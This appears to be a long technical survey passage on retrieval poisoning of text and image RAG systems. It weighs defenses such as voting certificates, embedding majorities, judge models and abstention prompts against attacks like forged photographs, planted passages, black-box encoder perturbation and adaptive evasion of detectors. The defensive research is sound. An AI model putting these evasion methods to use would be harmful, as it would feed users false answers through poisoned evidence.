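For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG counts votes from the retrieved passages. If b planted passages enter the top k, they push out the b lowest-ranked genuine ones and leave k − b. The right answer must still win if it leads the runner-up by more than b votes among the remaining genuine passages, because the planted passages can add at most b votes to the runner-up.

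For keywords, the proof determines which words the attacker can control. Suppose nine genuine passages about the old post office each give an answer, seven containing "red" and one containing "oak", and the attacker adds one passage. With μ at 2, "red" always survives. No genuine answer contains "green", so the attacker can raise its count only to 1 and it is always dropped. The attacker controls "oak" because it survives only if the planted passage also produces it. The certification program therefore runs the final step with and without "oak" and records the worse result. If the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, the program stops and counts the question as unprotected.

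This program needs the right answers and the genuine passages, so an operator can run it only on test questions. It calculates the share of those questions that no attacker within the limit could spoil, which doesn't guarantee that a visitor's next question is safe.

The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 2 7B, a small open language model, answered correctly using ten passages from Google Search per question. The last column is the certified accuracy when at most one passage is bad. Each collection had 100 questions.

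| Questions and method | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, clean | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, multiple choice, votes | 21 | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| News, short answers, keywords | 2 | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| News, short answers, probabilities | 2 | 61 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 10 | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, probabilities | 10 | 57 | 53 | 36 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, and the certificate covered most of the multiple-choice questions but only about a third of the other questions. For biographies, which a model graded from 0 to 100, raising η from 1 to 4 lowered the clean score from 70.6 to 62.4 and raised the certified score from roughly 39 to 42.

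Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and real attacks usually do less damage. On the short news questions, one passage from the *PoisonedRAG* attack made Mistral 7B give the attacker's answer 80 percent of the time. Counting keywords reduced this rate to 15 percent and raised accuracy from 16 to 72 percent. Adding probabilities reduced the rate to 11 percent and raised accuracy to 56 percent.

The loss on clean data varies more than the table suggests. With Mistral 7B, adding probabilities lowered clean accuracy by seven points on the short news questions. Putting three passages in each group removed that loss but lowered certified accuracy, because one bad passage then spoils a larger share of the answers. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retested the keyword version with eight passages per question. On Natural Questions, clean accuracy rose from 61 to 67 percent with Mistral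 7B but fell from 67 to 48 percent with another small model, Vicuna 7B.

### When genuine images outvote a forged one

To apply the voting rule to images, let c be the number of genuine images that lead to the right answer, w the number that lead by mistake to the attacker's answer, and b the number of planted images. If all the planted images support the same false answer, the right one wins when

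c > b + w

Images that don't show the answer support neither the correct answer nor the planted one, so the genuine images that do show it must outnumber the planted images, even if the model never misreads a genuine image. Xiang and colleagues accept the same limit for text. They argue that without such a majority, even a person couldn't answer accurately from the retrieved passages alone.

Two cases with k = 5 and one planted item show how much this matters. In the first, a visitor asks what color the old post office's door is, and the system retrieves four newspaper articles that mention a red door and one planted article that mentions a green one. In the second, the system searches the town archive, which has no genuine front view of the old post office, and retrieves the forged front view, a view from across the square, the new post office, the mail van and the beach.

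The table uses invented probabilities: 0.90 for "red" and 0.02 for "green" with each informative item, and 0.95 for "green" and 0.02 for "red" with the planted item. The system leaves out the three irrelevant photographs because they lead to "I don't know".

| | Four informative articles, one planted | One informative photograph, one forged, three irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, red to green | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
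| Keywords kept at α = 0.4 | red | green, red |
| Total probability, red and green | 3.62 and 1.03 | 0.92 and 0.97 |
| Answer with η = 0 | Red | Green |
| Answer with η = 1 | Red | From the model's memory |

In the archive, the vote ties, and no keyword threshold can keep "red" and drop "green" because each appears once. At η = 0, adding probabilities breaks the tie in favor of whichever photograph makes the model more confident. A forged close-up of the door may well make it more confident than a genuine picture taken from across a square.

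Setting η to 1 keeps the forgery's answer out. But even with no forgery in the corpus, the one informative photograph gives "red" a lead of only 0.88, so the system ignores the photograph and answers from memory. On the questions that Liang and colleagues used, the genuine image raised accuracy by about 34 points over memory alone. In a corpus with one informative picture per question, this setting would lose most of that gain.

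A tie is still better than a confident false answer if the system reports the tie. The archive could show the visitor both photographs and explain that they conflict. The attacker would then have prevented an answer without causing a false one. ReliabilityRAG would instead break the tie by rank, which favors the forgery if the rank reflects only similarity.

The instruction to reply "I don't know" also affects the vote. Without it, the model might guess from memory when shown a picture of the mail van or the beach, and three identical guesses would outvote the answers from the two pictures of the old post office. Those guesses help when the model remembers correctly, but its answers from memory were wrong about half the time on Liang and colleagues' questions.

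### How much redundancy a vote needs

If the archive also had a genuine front view, "red" would win by two votes to one. The attacker could restore the tie with a second forgery and win with a third, if all three reached the top five. The five-pair attack in *Poisoned-MRAG* filled all three retrieval places, so no vote among them could have helped. If the system retrieved all five planted pairs, at least six genuine pairs would have to support the right answer, so k would have to be at least 11.

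The next table shows how a larger k changes the odds against one forgery. It assumes that each genuine item independently shows the answer with the same probability, and that the model never misreads a genuine item.

| Probability that a genuine item shows the answer | k | Right answer wins | Tie | Forgery wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 26.2% | 42.2% | 31.6% |
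| 0.25 | 10 | 70.0% | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 96.9% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The first row is closer to a web search for a well-known fact, and the others are closer to a search for a visual detail. With enough informative images, voting would work for pictures too. But the last two rows are optimistic, because lower-ranked images are less likely to show the right subject, let alone the right detail, and a small archive may have no more pictures of the door. Xiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with text. Both clean and certified accuracy improved as they raised k from 2 to 20, but the gains shrank after ten passages because the later ones added little information.

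Before relying on a vote, an operator can measure how often the right answer leads by more than b votes on a set of test questions. A vision-language model answers each question from each of the top k images separately, and the operator counts the votes. The lead can depend on the subject, since a corpus may have dozens of useful photographs of a famous bridge but only one of a local post office.

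Some questions can't be answered from a single image. If a visitor asks whether the old post office is taller than the new one, and each photograph shows only one of the buildings, every group of one image produces "I don't know". Larger groups help only if both buildings land in the same group. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest breaking them into simpler ones. The system could ask for each building's height, but a photograph often shows relative size more clearly than height in meters.

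In a corpus of image-text pairs, a false caption can also affect how the model reads the other entries. Ruikun Luo and colleagues presented IRAG, a defense for such corpora, at the ACM Web Conference in 2026. According to Liang and colleagues, it isolates the retrieved image-text entries to reduce the influence of poisoned text. This should confine a false caption to its own entry. But isolation alone can't show which of two conflicting photographs is genuine, and an edited photograph can mislead without any false text.

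### Retrieving more images without separating them

A simpler approach is to retrieve more images and pass them all to the model together, since the genuine images may dilute the planted one. Shereen and colleagues tested this on their universal page. They also raised k from 1 to 5 for pages that target a single question, again with SmolVLM writing the answers. The table shows the average similarity between SmolVLM's answer and the attacker's for the single-question pages.

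| Encoder | Page prepared for k = 1, one page passed on | Page prepared for k = 1, five passed on | Page prepared for k = 5, five passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.57 |
| ColPali | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| GME | 0.56 | −0.11 | −0.07 |

The attack tuned for one page failed when the model received five. When the attacker expected five pages and tuned the planted page alongside others, the attack regained much of its effect with CLIP, but not with ColPali or GME. The ColPali result is weak evidence that extra pages dilute the attack, because the attack had already failed with a single page. The GME result is better evidence that the defense can work against an adaptive attacker.

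The difference may come from the other pages the model received. Before any attack, CLIP's top five results included a relevant page for only 44 percent of test questions, compared with 98 percent for ColPali and 94 percent for GME. With CLIP, the model therefore often received the planted page without a relevant one. Each average also covers only five runs. At least one CLIP run reproduced the attacker's answer word for word, so the 0.57 average probably mixes successes and failures.

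These scores may not apply to believable false answers. Failed attacks score around zero here, compared with 0.46 in the same study's main test, so the attacker's answer in this experiment was probably a refusal to reply. A model may ignore a refusal more readily than a believable false answer when four other pages contain useful information.

The page prepared for GME with k = 5 still scored 0.81 when it was the only image the model received. If the model answered from each page separately, it would again receive this page alone, which favors the page, but the resulting answer would count as only one vote.

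Shereen and colleagues concede that majority voting could easily detect their attacks, since they plant only one image, but add that it often slows the system and might lower accuracy on clean data. They are probably right about detecting the universal page, because the system can discard refusals and a single relevant page can then supply the answer. Voting seems less effective than they suggest against a believable false answer. In the study's main collection, exactly one page is relevant to each question, so a forged page would usually tie with it. The other collection averages 2.5 relevant pages per question, and voting should do better there if those pages repeat the same fact.

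Adding more retrieved images gave less protection against edited photographs. Liang and colleagues took 180 cases in which the edited photograph ranked first among 30,000 COCO pictures and gave each model the top three images instead of one. The average rate at which models gave the attacker's answer fell only from 70.6 to 63.1 percent. The drop was largest for Llama 4 Maverick, at 11.1 percentage points, and smallest for Qwen3.5, at 3.3.

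The test probably gave the models little chance to correct the falsehood, because the corpora apparently didn't include the genuine versions of the edited photographs. For a question about a rooster's toes, the other two images might have shown different birds or no birds at all. The result therefore shows that two mostly irrelevant pictures offer little protection, but not how a model would respond to two genuine photographs of the same subject.

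A vote would have done no better in this setting. If the other two images lead to "I don't know", the only vote comes from the forged image, and the attack's success rate should return to about 70.6 percent because separating the images removes the small benefit of dilution.

### Choosing a majority by embedding

PRA-RAG, the system that Tan and colleagues developed for text, avoids answering from every passage, which takes many model calls. It looks for a majority among the passages' embeddings before the model writes anything. With its default settings, it works as follows:

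1. It retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible subsets of three.
2. It joins the three embeddings in each subset into one long vector.
3. It finds the subset whose vector lies at the center of the smallest ball containing more than half of the 56 vectors, with distance measured as an angle.
4. It averages the three embeddings in that subset, giving more weight to passages closer to the question, and passes the average to the model.

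The method relies on most subsets containing no planted passage. If K is the number of passages, n the size of a subset and b the number of planted passages, this requires

C(K − b, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from K. With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean. With two, only 20 are. The default settings therefore tolerate one bad passage, whereas an ordinary vote among eight could tolerate three if the other five all gave the right answer.

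PRA-RAG provably limits how far poisoning can move the selected vector. Suppose a ball of radius R around the original choice still contains more than half of the subsets after any allowed change. A ball of radius at most R around the new choice also contains more than half. The two balls must share at least one subset, so their centers are at most 2R apart. Finding the exact center takes too much computation, so Tan and colleagues use an approximation that gives a bound of three times an estimated radius.

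This guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it bounds the position of a vector rather than the answer. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions under the *PoisonedRAG* attack, the bound averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. For Vicuna 7B, it reached 134 degrees in one test, and a bound above 90 degrees allows the meaning to change completely.

In practice, PRA-RAG did much better than its bound suggests. The table compares it with the keyword version of RobustRAG in Tan and colleagues' tests, when one of the eight passages came from *PoisonedRAG*. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage that matched the attacker's answer.

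| Model and questions | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 26 / 46 | 66 / 9 | 62 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 17 / 48 | 56 / 24 | 37 / 3 |
| Vicuna 7B, Natural Questions | 31 / 45 | 40 / 8 | 49 / 1 |
| Vicuna 7B, HotpotQA | 23 / 43 | 31 / 10 | 49 / 0 |

Attacks always succeeded less often against PRA-RAG than against RobustRAG, but with Mistral 7B, PRA-RAG also gave fewer correct answers. Tan and colleagues tried three other attacks, none of them designed to get past PRA-RAG. They also tested it with four planted passages among 20. Only 28 percent of the possible subsets of five contained no planted passage, well short of the required majority, yet the attacker's answer appeared in at most 2 percent of cases. The planted passages were probably easy to tell apart by their embeddings, so the low success rates may be due more to weak attacks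 than to the guarantee.

Edited photographs would remove that advantage. Tan and colleagues write that their threat model doesn't require clean and planted passages to be geometrically separable, but their proof that the method selects a clean subset assumes a gap between them. They acknowledge that without this gap, no geometric method can guarantee a clean subset. In the town archive, a genuine front view may lie closer to its forged copy than to any other picture.

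PRA-RAG's condition also counts clean items rather than informative ones. In the archive example with five photographs, one of them forged, six of the ten possible pairs are clean, so the condition holds for subsets of two. But three of those six pairs are drawn only from the photographs of the new post office, the mail van and the beach, so the system could select a clean pair that doesn't show the old post office.

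## Judges and prompts that make the answering model doubt an image

Besides using voting to outnumber a forgery, an operator can try to make a model doubt the image. A judge is a separate model that checks whether the retrieved image is relevant to the question and whether the answer agrees with the image. A warning prompt tells the answering model that the evidence may be false or insufficient. A cross-checking prompt tells the answering model to compare the image with its own knowledge or with other evidence before it replies.

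None of these defenses needs adapting for images, because vision-language models can follow such instructions about a picture. But their likely effects on the forged front view from the town archive differ.

| Measure | What the model must decide | Forged front view, green door |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Is the image relevant, and does the answer agree with it? | Passes, because the image is relevant and "green" agrees with it |
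| Warning prompt | Is the evidence good enough to answer from? | Probably passes, because the door is clearly visible |
| Cross-checking prompt | Does the image agree with memory or other evidence? | Fails only if the model knows the door or has another picture of it |

### What a judge catches

Shereen and colleagues tested judges on their white-box page screenshots. The judge answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the image could help answer the user's question (a check much like a reranker's), whether the answer agreed with the image, and whether the answer was relevant to the question. The three small models that wrote the answers also served as judges.

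Each cell in the table gives the average scores for the three questions in that order. A high score means the judge accepted the attack.

| Planted page aimed at | Judge | Attack not trained on a judge | Attack trained on other judges | Attack trained on this judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | InternVL3-2B | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.87 / 0.79 / 0.86 |
| One question | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.03 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
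| One question | SmolVLM | 0.63 / 0.52 / 0.22 | 0.63 / 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Every question | InternVL3-2B | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.89 / 0.86 / 0.87 |
| Every question | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Every question | SmolVLM | 0.49 / 0.38 / 0.05 | 0.51 / 0.38 / 0.06 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.99 |

InternVL3 and Qwen2.5 would have caught nearly every attack that was not trained on them. SmolVLM judged about half of the planted pages relevant but rejected most of the answers. The universal page was easy to catch because it makes the model refuse to reply, and a refusal is not a relevant answer.

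The test may also have been easier than it looks for pages aimed at one question. A yes-or-no verdict can only score 0 or 1, but the highest scores in those rows include 0.06 and 0.13, so the averages probably include questions the page wasn't aimed at. Any competent judge should reject the page for those questions.

A more serious gap is that Shereen and colleagues report no scores for unpoisoned pages. A judge that rejected every page would also score zero. Even a perfect judge would reject many pages without an attack, because retrievers often return the wrong page. ColPali put a relevant page first for 67 percent of the questions, so the judge would reject its first result about a third of the time. Rejecting an irrelevant page may improve the answer, but an operator can't treat each rejection as a sign of poisoning.

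### When the attacker trains against the judge

Once the attacker included the judge in the optimization, that judge's scores rose to between 0.79 and 1.00, but the other judges still rejected the attack about as firmly as before. Shereen and colleagues conclude that a judge cannot make such a system more robust. This is right if the attacker knows which judge the operator runs and can run a copy, as anyone can with an open model, but it seems too pessimistic if the attacker can't identify the judge.

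Such a judge should come from a different model family than the answering model, which an attacker may already have optimized against. An operator could also require two judges to agree. An attacker could respond by training against several candidate judges at once. Nobody seems to have tested that, but another experiment by Shereen and colleagues suggests it would be harder. When they optimized one page against all three encoders and all three answering models at once, it reached GME's top five in only 20 percent of runs, compared with 100 percent for a page made for GME and one answering model. With CLIP, however, the jointly optimized page still came first every time.

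Secrecy is a weak basis for a defense, though, because researchers have developed ways to identify a model from its output, and an attacker who can query the system may learn from its replies whether a page got through. The evidence that attacks don't carry over to other judges also comes from only three judges, each with two to four billion parameters. However, the study reports only judge scores for the pages trained to pass a judge, not whether those pages still ranked first. Training them to pass a judge as well as to fool a retriever and an answering model may have made them less effective.

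The attacker can avoid this work by planting an edited photograph. The picture of the old post office would be relevant to the question, and the answer "green" would be relevant and match the picture. If the answering model said "red" despite the forgery, the judge would mark that answer as unfaithful. This kind of judge is therefore suited to perturbed pages, whose visible content is unrelated to the question, but does little against semantic edits.

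### When the image contradicts what the model knows

A model needs some reason to think a picture is wrong before it can reject a semantic edit. Its own knowledge might provide one, but by default it gives little protection. In tests by Liang and colleagues, an edited photograph overrode a correct answer from memory in 62.4 percent of cases on average. Rates for the six models ranged from 59.6 percent for Llama 4 Maverick to 65.1 percent for Kimi-K2.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 60.7 percent and GPT-5.4 at 64.9 percent.

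The attack succeeded in about 77 percent of cases where the model had not answered correctly on its own, as calculated from the published averages. The success rate was about 15 percentage points lower where the model had answered correctly.

These results limit what a defense can achieve if it relies on the model noticing a conflict. Let p be the share of questions that the model can answer from memory, r the attack's success rate on those questions, and A its success rate on all questions. If the defense made the model keep every correct answer it already had, and changed nothing else, the attack would still succeed on

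A − p · r

of the questions. The table applies this to the averages for the six models, in percent. Easy questions are those that two screening models had both answered correctly without a picture, and hard ones those that both had got wrong.

| Questions | Answered from memory (p) | Attack success on those (r) | Attack success on all (A) | Left after a perfect defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.1 | 60.6 | 63.3 | 16 |
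| Hard | 20.6 | 69.1 | 76.4 | 62 |
| All | 49.3 | 62.4 | 69.8 | 39 |

A perfect defense of this kind would stop three quarters of the successful attacks on easy questions but fewer than one in five on hard ones. The hard questions are also the ones for which image retrieval is most useful.

The 62.4 percent does not necessarily reflect a fixed weakness of the models. Some of the "known" answers must be lucky guesses. One question asks whether a coin has an odd or even number of stars, and a model that guesses will be right half the time. A model shown a conflicting picture will abandon a guess more readily than an answer it knows, which may explain why the rate is higher on hard questions. The prompt also told the models to answer based on the retrieved image, without warning that it might be false. A model may have detected the conflict and followed the instruction anyway.

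### Warning that the evidence may be bad

That instruction is easy to change, but no one seems to have published a test of a warning prompt on poisoned images. The closest research is on abstention, where a model should decline to answer because the evidence is missing, damaged or contradictory.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) used exam questions with images and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by masking part of the picture or introducing a contradiction. One test used a prompt that pressed the model to abstain when unsure and stated consequences for wrong answers. A separate test kept the ordinary prompt but added a verifier, an extra model call that could replace the answer with "I don't know". Each cell gives the percentage of answerable questions answered correctly, then the percentage of unanswerable ones on which the system abstained.

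| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that presses for abstention | Ordinary prompt with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 / 1.2 | 59.7 / 41.7 | 38.2 / 82.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.3 / 4.9 | 61.8 / 37.2 | 53.6 / 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 / 4.0 | 47.3 / 18.2 | 36.0 / 56.2 |

Without encouragement, the models almost never abstained. The stronger prompt lowered Claude's accuracy by only one point, a small loss for the added caution, but Claude still answered more than half of the unanswerable questions. The verifier caught most of those but also rejected roughly half of the answerable ones. Asking GPT-5 to rate its own confidence, without pressing it to abstain, raised its correct abstentions from 4.9 to 39.0 percent but lowered its accuracy to 62.8 percent. Step-by-step reasoning alone changed little. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may balance accuracy and abstention better.

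The kind of flaw in the evidence also mattered. Models abstained when an image or text was absent, but tended to reconcile degraded or contradictory evidence into an answer. A poisoned image counts as contradictory evidence if the model detects a contradiction, which it may not.

More refusals do not prove that a model recognizes bad evidence. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested three small models on questions that their images could not answer. Telling the models to refuse when the image gave too little evidence or left the answer uncertain raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. With InternVL3-2B, however, a vague instruction to refuse anything that "should not be answered" raised refusals even more, by 33 to 41 points. Placing the instruction after the question instead of before it raised refusals by 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B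 but lowered them by about eight for both InternVL3 models. An operator would have to tune such a prompt for each answering model and retest it after every upgrade.

Models also misjudge when to abstain in ordinary use. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested them on spatial questions about hidden objects and misleading camera angles. It measured the share of abstentions that were justified and the share of difficult views on which models abstained, and no model exceeded 55 percent on both. Changing a model's internal activations may work better than prompting it to abstain. *Dr. No* (2026) reports that this method beat an abstention prompt on all three parts of a test with LLaVA 1.6, with the largest gains where the question or the answer options did not fit the image.

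The abstention results overstate how well refusal would protect against poisoning, because a good forgery fits the question. The forged front view shows the door clearly and in good light, so a model told to refuse when the evidence is insufficient has no reason to refuse. The model could instead be warned that images may be *false*, but without a second source it can respond only by distrusting genuine photographs as much as forged ones.

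### Comparing the image with memory or other evidence

Cross-checking gives the model something to compare the image with. *CC-VQA* (2026) describes a thorough version for questions that combine a picture with outside knowledge. The model first writes out what it learned in training, in the same form as a retrieved passage. It then identifies where this passage conflicts with the retrieved ones and which visual details are relevant to those conflicts, and uses that analysis when it answers. TrustRAG's self-assessment stage does something similar for text.

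Comparing a photograph with the model's memory works only if the model has relevant knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses photographs of everyday objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry, and asks what color the object usually is. A model can answer that from memory because all strawberries are much alike. But the old post office has one particular door, and a model that has never read about it can only guess, so comparing the photograph with its answer gives no useful warning.

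When a passage contradicts what a model already knows, the passage's format can affect which one the model follows. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models passages that contradicted their memory, either as text or as an image of the same text. On one of two question sets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image 2.5 times as often as the text, and GPT-5.4 followed it 1.4 times as often. GPT-4o followed images more often on one set and text more often on the other, while most open models showed little difference. This matters for page screenshots because the same false sentence may persuade some models more as an image than as text.

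Lee and colleagues also tried instructing models to consider text and image evidence together when the two supported different false answers. When the image came first, GPT-5.4 followed the two about equally often without the instruction, but followed the image six times as often as the text with it. The same instruction made Qwen2.5-VL-7B's choices more balanced. Telling a model to focus on one kind of evidence gave similarly erratic results.

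Swapping the order of text and image reversed the preference of eight of the 13 models on one question set. An operator who relies on cross-checking could therefore run the comparison in both orders, which takes another model call, and treat a changed answer as a warning.

Further training helped somewhat more than prompting. After Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on conflicting evidence, it followed misleading images less often and reliable ones slightly more often. The training hardly reduced the model's strong preference for text when the image came first. All these experiments used pictures of text, and results may differ for photographs.

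Models sometimes answer from memory despite what they retrieve. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, paired a false written statement about a person, building or artwork with either its name or its photograph. The models usually answered from memory more often when given the photograph. Asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory 2 percent of the time when given the name and 83 percent when given the photograph. The researchers trace this to timing inside the network. When the model reads a building's name, the false statement suppresses what it recalls about the building. The model takes longer to recognize the building from a photograph, so the suppression comes too late.

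That tendency might weaken some dirty-label pairs, in which the photograph is genuine and the falsehood is in the text, but it is too inconsistent to count as a defense. The larger Gemma-3-27B hardly showed it, and step-by-step reasoning had little effect on it. It also does not apply when the photograph itself contains the falsehood.

Planting several items could also make a model more likely to follow them over its own knowledge. In a few examples from *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), most models relied on their own knowledge when one piece of evidence contradicted it, but were more likely to follow outside sources when given more of them.

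### What a model gives up by trusting its memory

A system retrieves images because the model may be wrong or out of date. If the town repainted the post office door last month, a new photograph should overrule what the model learned in training. But a forged photograph would look the same to the model, because both are clear pictures that contradict a stored fact.

Researchers reward different responses depending on what they want to measure. *SegSub* (2025) alters images so that they contradict a model's knowledge and counts an answer as correct if it follows the altered image. In a poisoning test, the same answer would count as a successful attack. When two images contradict each other, SegSub treats the conflict as a reason to ask for more information. This is sensible for an archive too, because the model doesn't have to decide whether to trust its memory over the picture.

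*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) shifted models toward their memory by strengthening certain attention heads, the internal components that control which parts of the input a model draws on. On recolored objects, where the models had mostly followed the picture, this made them answer with the stored fact more often. But the adjustment doesn't distinguish a forged picture from a genuine one that corrects an outdated fact the model has stored.

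The average accuracies that Liang and colleagues measured, 83.6 percent with the genuine image and 49.3 percent from memory, give an idea of the price. Suppose that a share f of all questions retrieves a poisoned image, and that the model answers a share a of those correctly anyway. Following the images is then no better than ignoring them when

83.6 · (1 − f) + 100 · a · f = 49.3

If the model gets every poisoned question wrong, f is 41 percent. The attack failed in 30.2 percent of cases, so a is at most 0.302, which would raise f to 64 percent. An operator who cares only about average accuracy should therefore prefer the model's memory only if poison reaches about half of all questions. Few attackers would need to poison that many, since most want to falsify only a handful of answers.

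Average accuracy is the wrong measure where one false answer can do great harm. For questions about drug doses or safety signs, an operator may accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent a single successful forgery. If the operator can list those questions in advance, a rule that distrusts images only for them would not affect accuracy on other questions. The rule should also lead to a refusal or a human check rather than an answer from memory, because the model would still answer wrongly when it doesn't know the answer itself.

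## How far the published tests can be trusted

A published test usually pairs a defense with a few attacks that researchers had already described. A real attacker can choose the attack after learning which defense is in place. If s(a, D) is the success rate of attack a against defense D, the rate that matters to an operator is the highest one:

S(D) = maxₐ s(a, D)

where a stands for any attack the intruder can afford. A test with one fixed attack gives a single value of s, which may be far below S(D). It therefore puts an upper bound on the protection. If a filter cuts a known attack's success from 90 to 10 percent, another attack may still reach 90.

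Adaptive tests estimate S(D) more closely, but they can also miss the best attack, as early tests of diffusion purifiers did. In tests on page screenshots, attackers who planned for the defense recovered part of their success when the system forwarded five pages instead of one. They recovered nearly all of it when the defense used a judge they had trained their attack against.

### Attacks that need access to the models

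Tests can also overstate the danger by giving the attacker more access than a real one would have. Shereen and colleagues tuned their pages to open answering models of two to four billion parameters, and the pages failed on models they weren't tuned to. These results are weak evidence that the attack threatens a large commercial model whose internals are secret.

But a system with a closed answering model may still use a public encoder such as CLIP. An attacker who guesses the encoder can download it and tune an image's ranking offline. Yang and colleagues also ran their attack on medical collections without access to the encoder's internals. They nudged each image in random directions, measured how its similarity to a target changed, and used those changes to estimate which pixels to alter. The results were close to those with full access. One image took about 4.4 minutes, and all 40 took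 about three hours. The method still needs a similarity score for every trial image, which a chatbot that returns only answers doesn't provide.

None of this applies to semantic edits, which need no access to a model and misled even GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Adaptive attacks on text defenses

Text defenses have faced more adaptive attacks than image defenses, with mixed results. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) tested a filter based on attention weights, which indicate how much a model draws on each part of its input as it writes. The filter calculates each retrieved passage's percentage of the total weight. If the variance of these percentages exceeds 26.2, it removes the passage with the largest share. It repeats this until the variance no longer exceeds 26.2 or it has removed the assumed number of poisoned passages, which was one in ten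 in the main tests.

If one of ten passages has a share of s percent and the other nine have equal shares, the variance is

(s − 10)² / 9

A passage that gets 40 percent of the attention produces a variance of 100, well above the threshold. To stay below it, the attacker has to mislead the model with a passage that gets less than about 25 percent of the attention.

Choudhary and colleagues built an attack that searches for wording with both properties. On multiple-choice news questions, it succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with an average of 6.6 percent for ordinary attacks against the same filter. Its highest rate on any question set was 35 percent, still below the rate without a defense. Each set had only 20 questions, so the 95 percent confidence interval for that highest rate is roughly 18 to 57 percent. The attack also needed full access to the model and up to 10,000 seconds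 (about three hours) per question. The researchers consider that impractical at scale, but three hours is little time for someone who wants to falsify one important answer.

The filter would be risky for images even without an attacker. It depends on at least two genuine passages supporting the right answer, and Choudhary and colleagues warn that it may remove genuine evidence if very few do. If only one of the town archive's retrieved photographs shows the old post office's door, the model should draw mostly on that photograph, but the filter treats such heavy reliance on one item as suspicious.

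RAGuard, the text filter from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, removes passages that are too similar to the question. It also splits each passage in two and compares the perplexity of the halves, because perplexity often varies more within poisoned text. On Natural Questions, it missed 3.8 percent of *PoisonedRAG* passages and removed 2.8 percent of genuine ones. The study reports that RAGuard also withstood two adaptive attacks.

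The released code for *PoisonedRAG* puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, rebuilt RAGuard and deleted only that question from the passages. The retriever still returned 93 percent of the shortened passages, but the share that the rebuilt filter missed rose from 19.1 to 76.3 percent. The rebuilt filter started from a higher miss rate than the original, perhaps because it used a different retriever and corpus. According to Kumar and Sahaym, RAGuard's own evaluation included paraphrased poison but no test with the question removed.

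Image attacks can contain similar giveaways, such as the exact copies in the dirty-label pairs of *Poisoned-MRAG*.

In one text study, an attacker who adapted to the defense gained nothing by doing so. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested attacks on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The system uses LightRAG, which retrieves both passages and entries from a graph of facts that it extracts from the documents. The defense filtered passages by source, checked facts in the graph, and compared each answer with the evidence it cited.

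This is weak evidence that the defense can recognize false statements. The source filter withholds passages from any document that isn't on an approved list, so rewording a passage can't get it past the filter. In the main tests, the answer check never identified a contradiction. It only marked answers as unconfirmed. Every configuration that included the check refused 69 to 80 percent of the poisoned questions, and clean accuracy fell by up to 74 points.

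Knowing how a defense works helps an attacker only if the attacker can change what the defense measures. An attacker can easily change wording or pixels but would struggle to change which sources are on an approved list. Even so, He found that text from an unapproved document got past the source filter and reached the model through descriptions in the graph. An image archive could have the same gap if it withheld an unapproved photograph but still gave the model a caption generated from it.

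### When a good ranking catches nothing

Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calculating AUROC doesn't require a threshold for flagging items, but an operator has to set one before seeing the next attack.

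Suppose the town archive's genuine photographs get suspicion scores between 0.01 and 0.05, and the forgeries used to set up the detector score about 0.9. The operator sets the threshold at 0.5. A new editing tool then produces forgeries that score 0.2. Every new forgery still scores higher than every genuine photograph, so the AUROC is 1, but the detector catches none of the new forgeries because they score below the threshold.

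Kumar and Sahaym measured a similar failure in their own text detector, which had partly learned to recognize poisoned medical texts by their short length. When they padded those texts to a normal length with shuffled words, the AUROC remained high at 0.953, but the detector missed 98.6 percent of them at its existing threshold. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean texts, it would have missed 32.1 percent.

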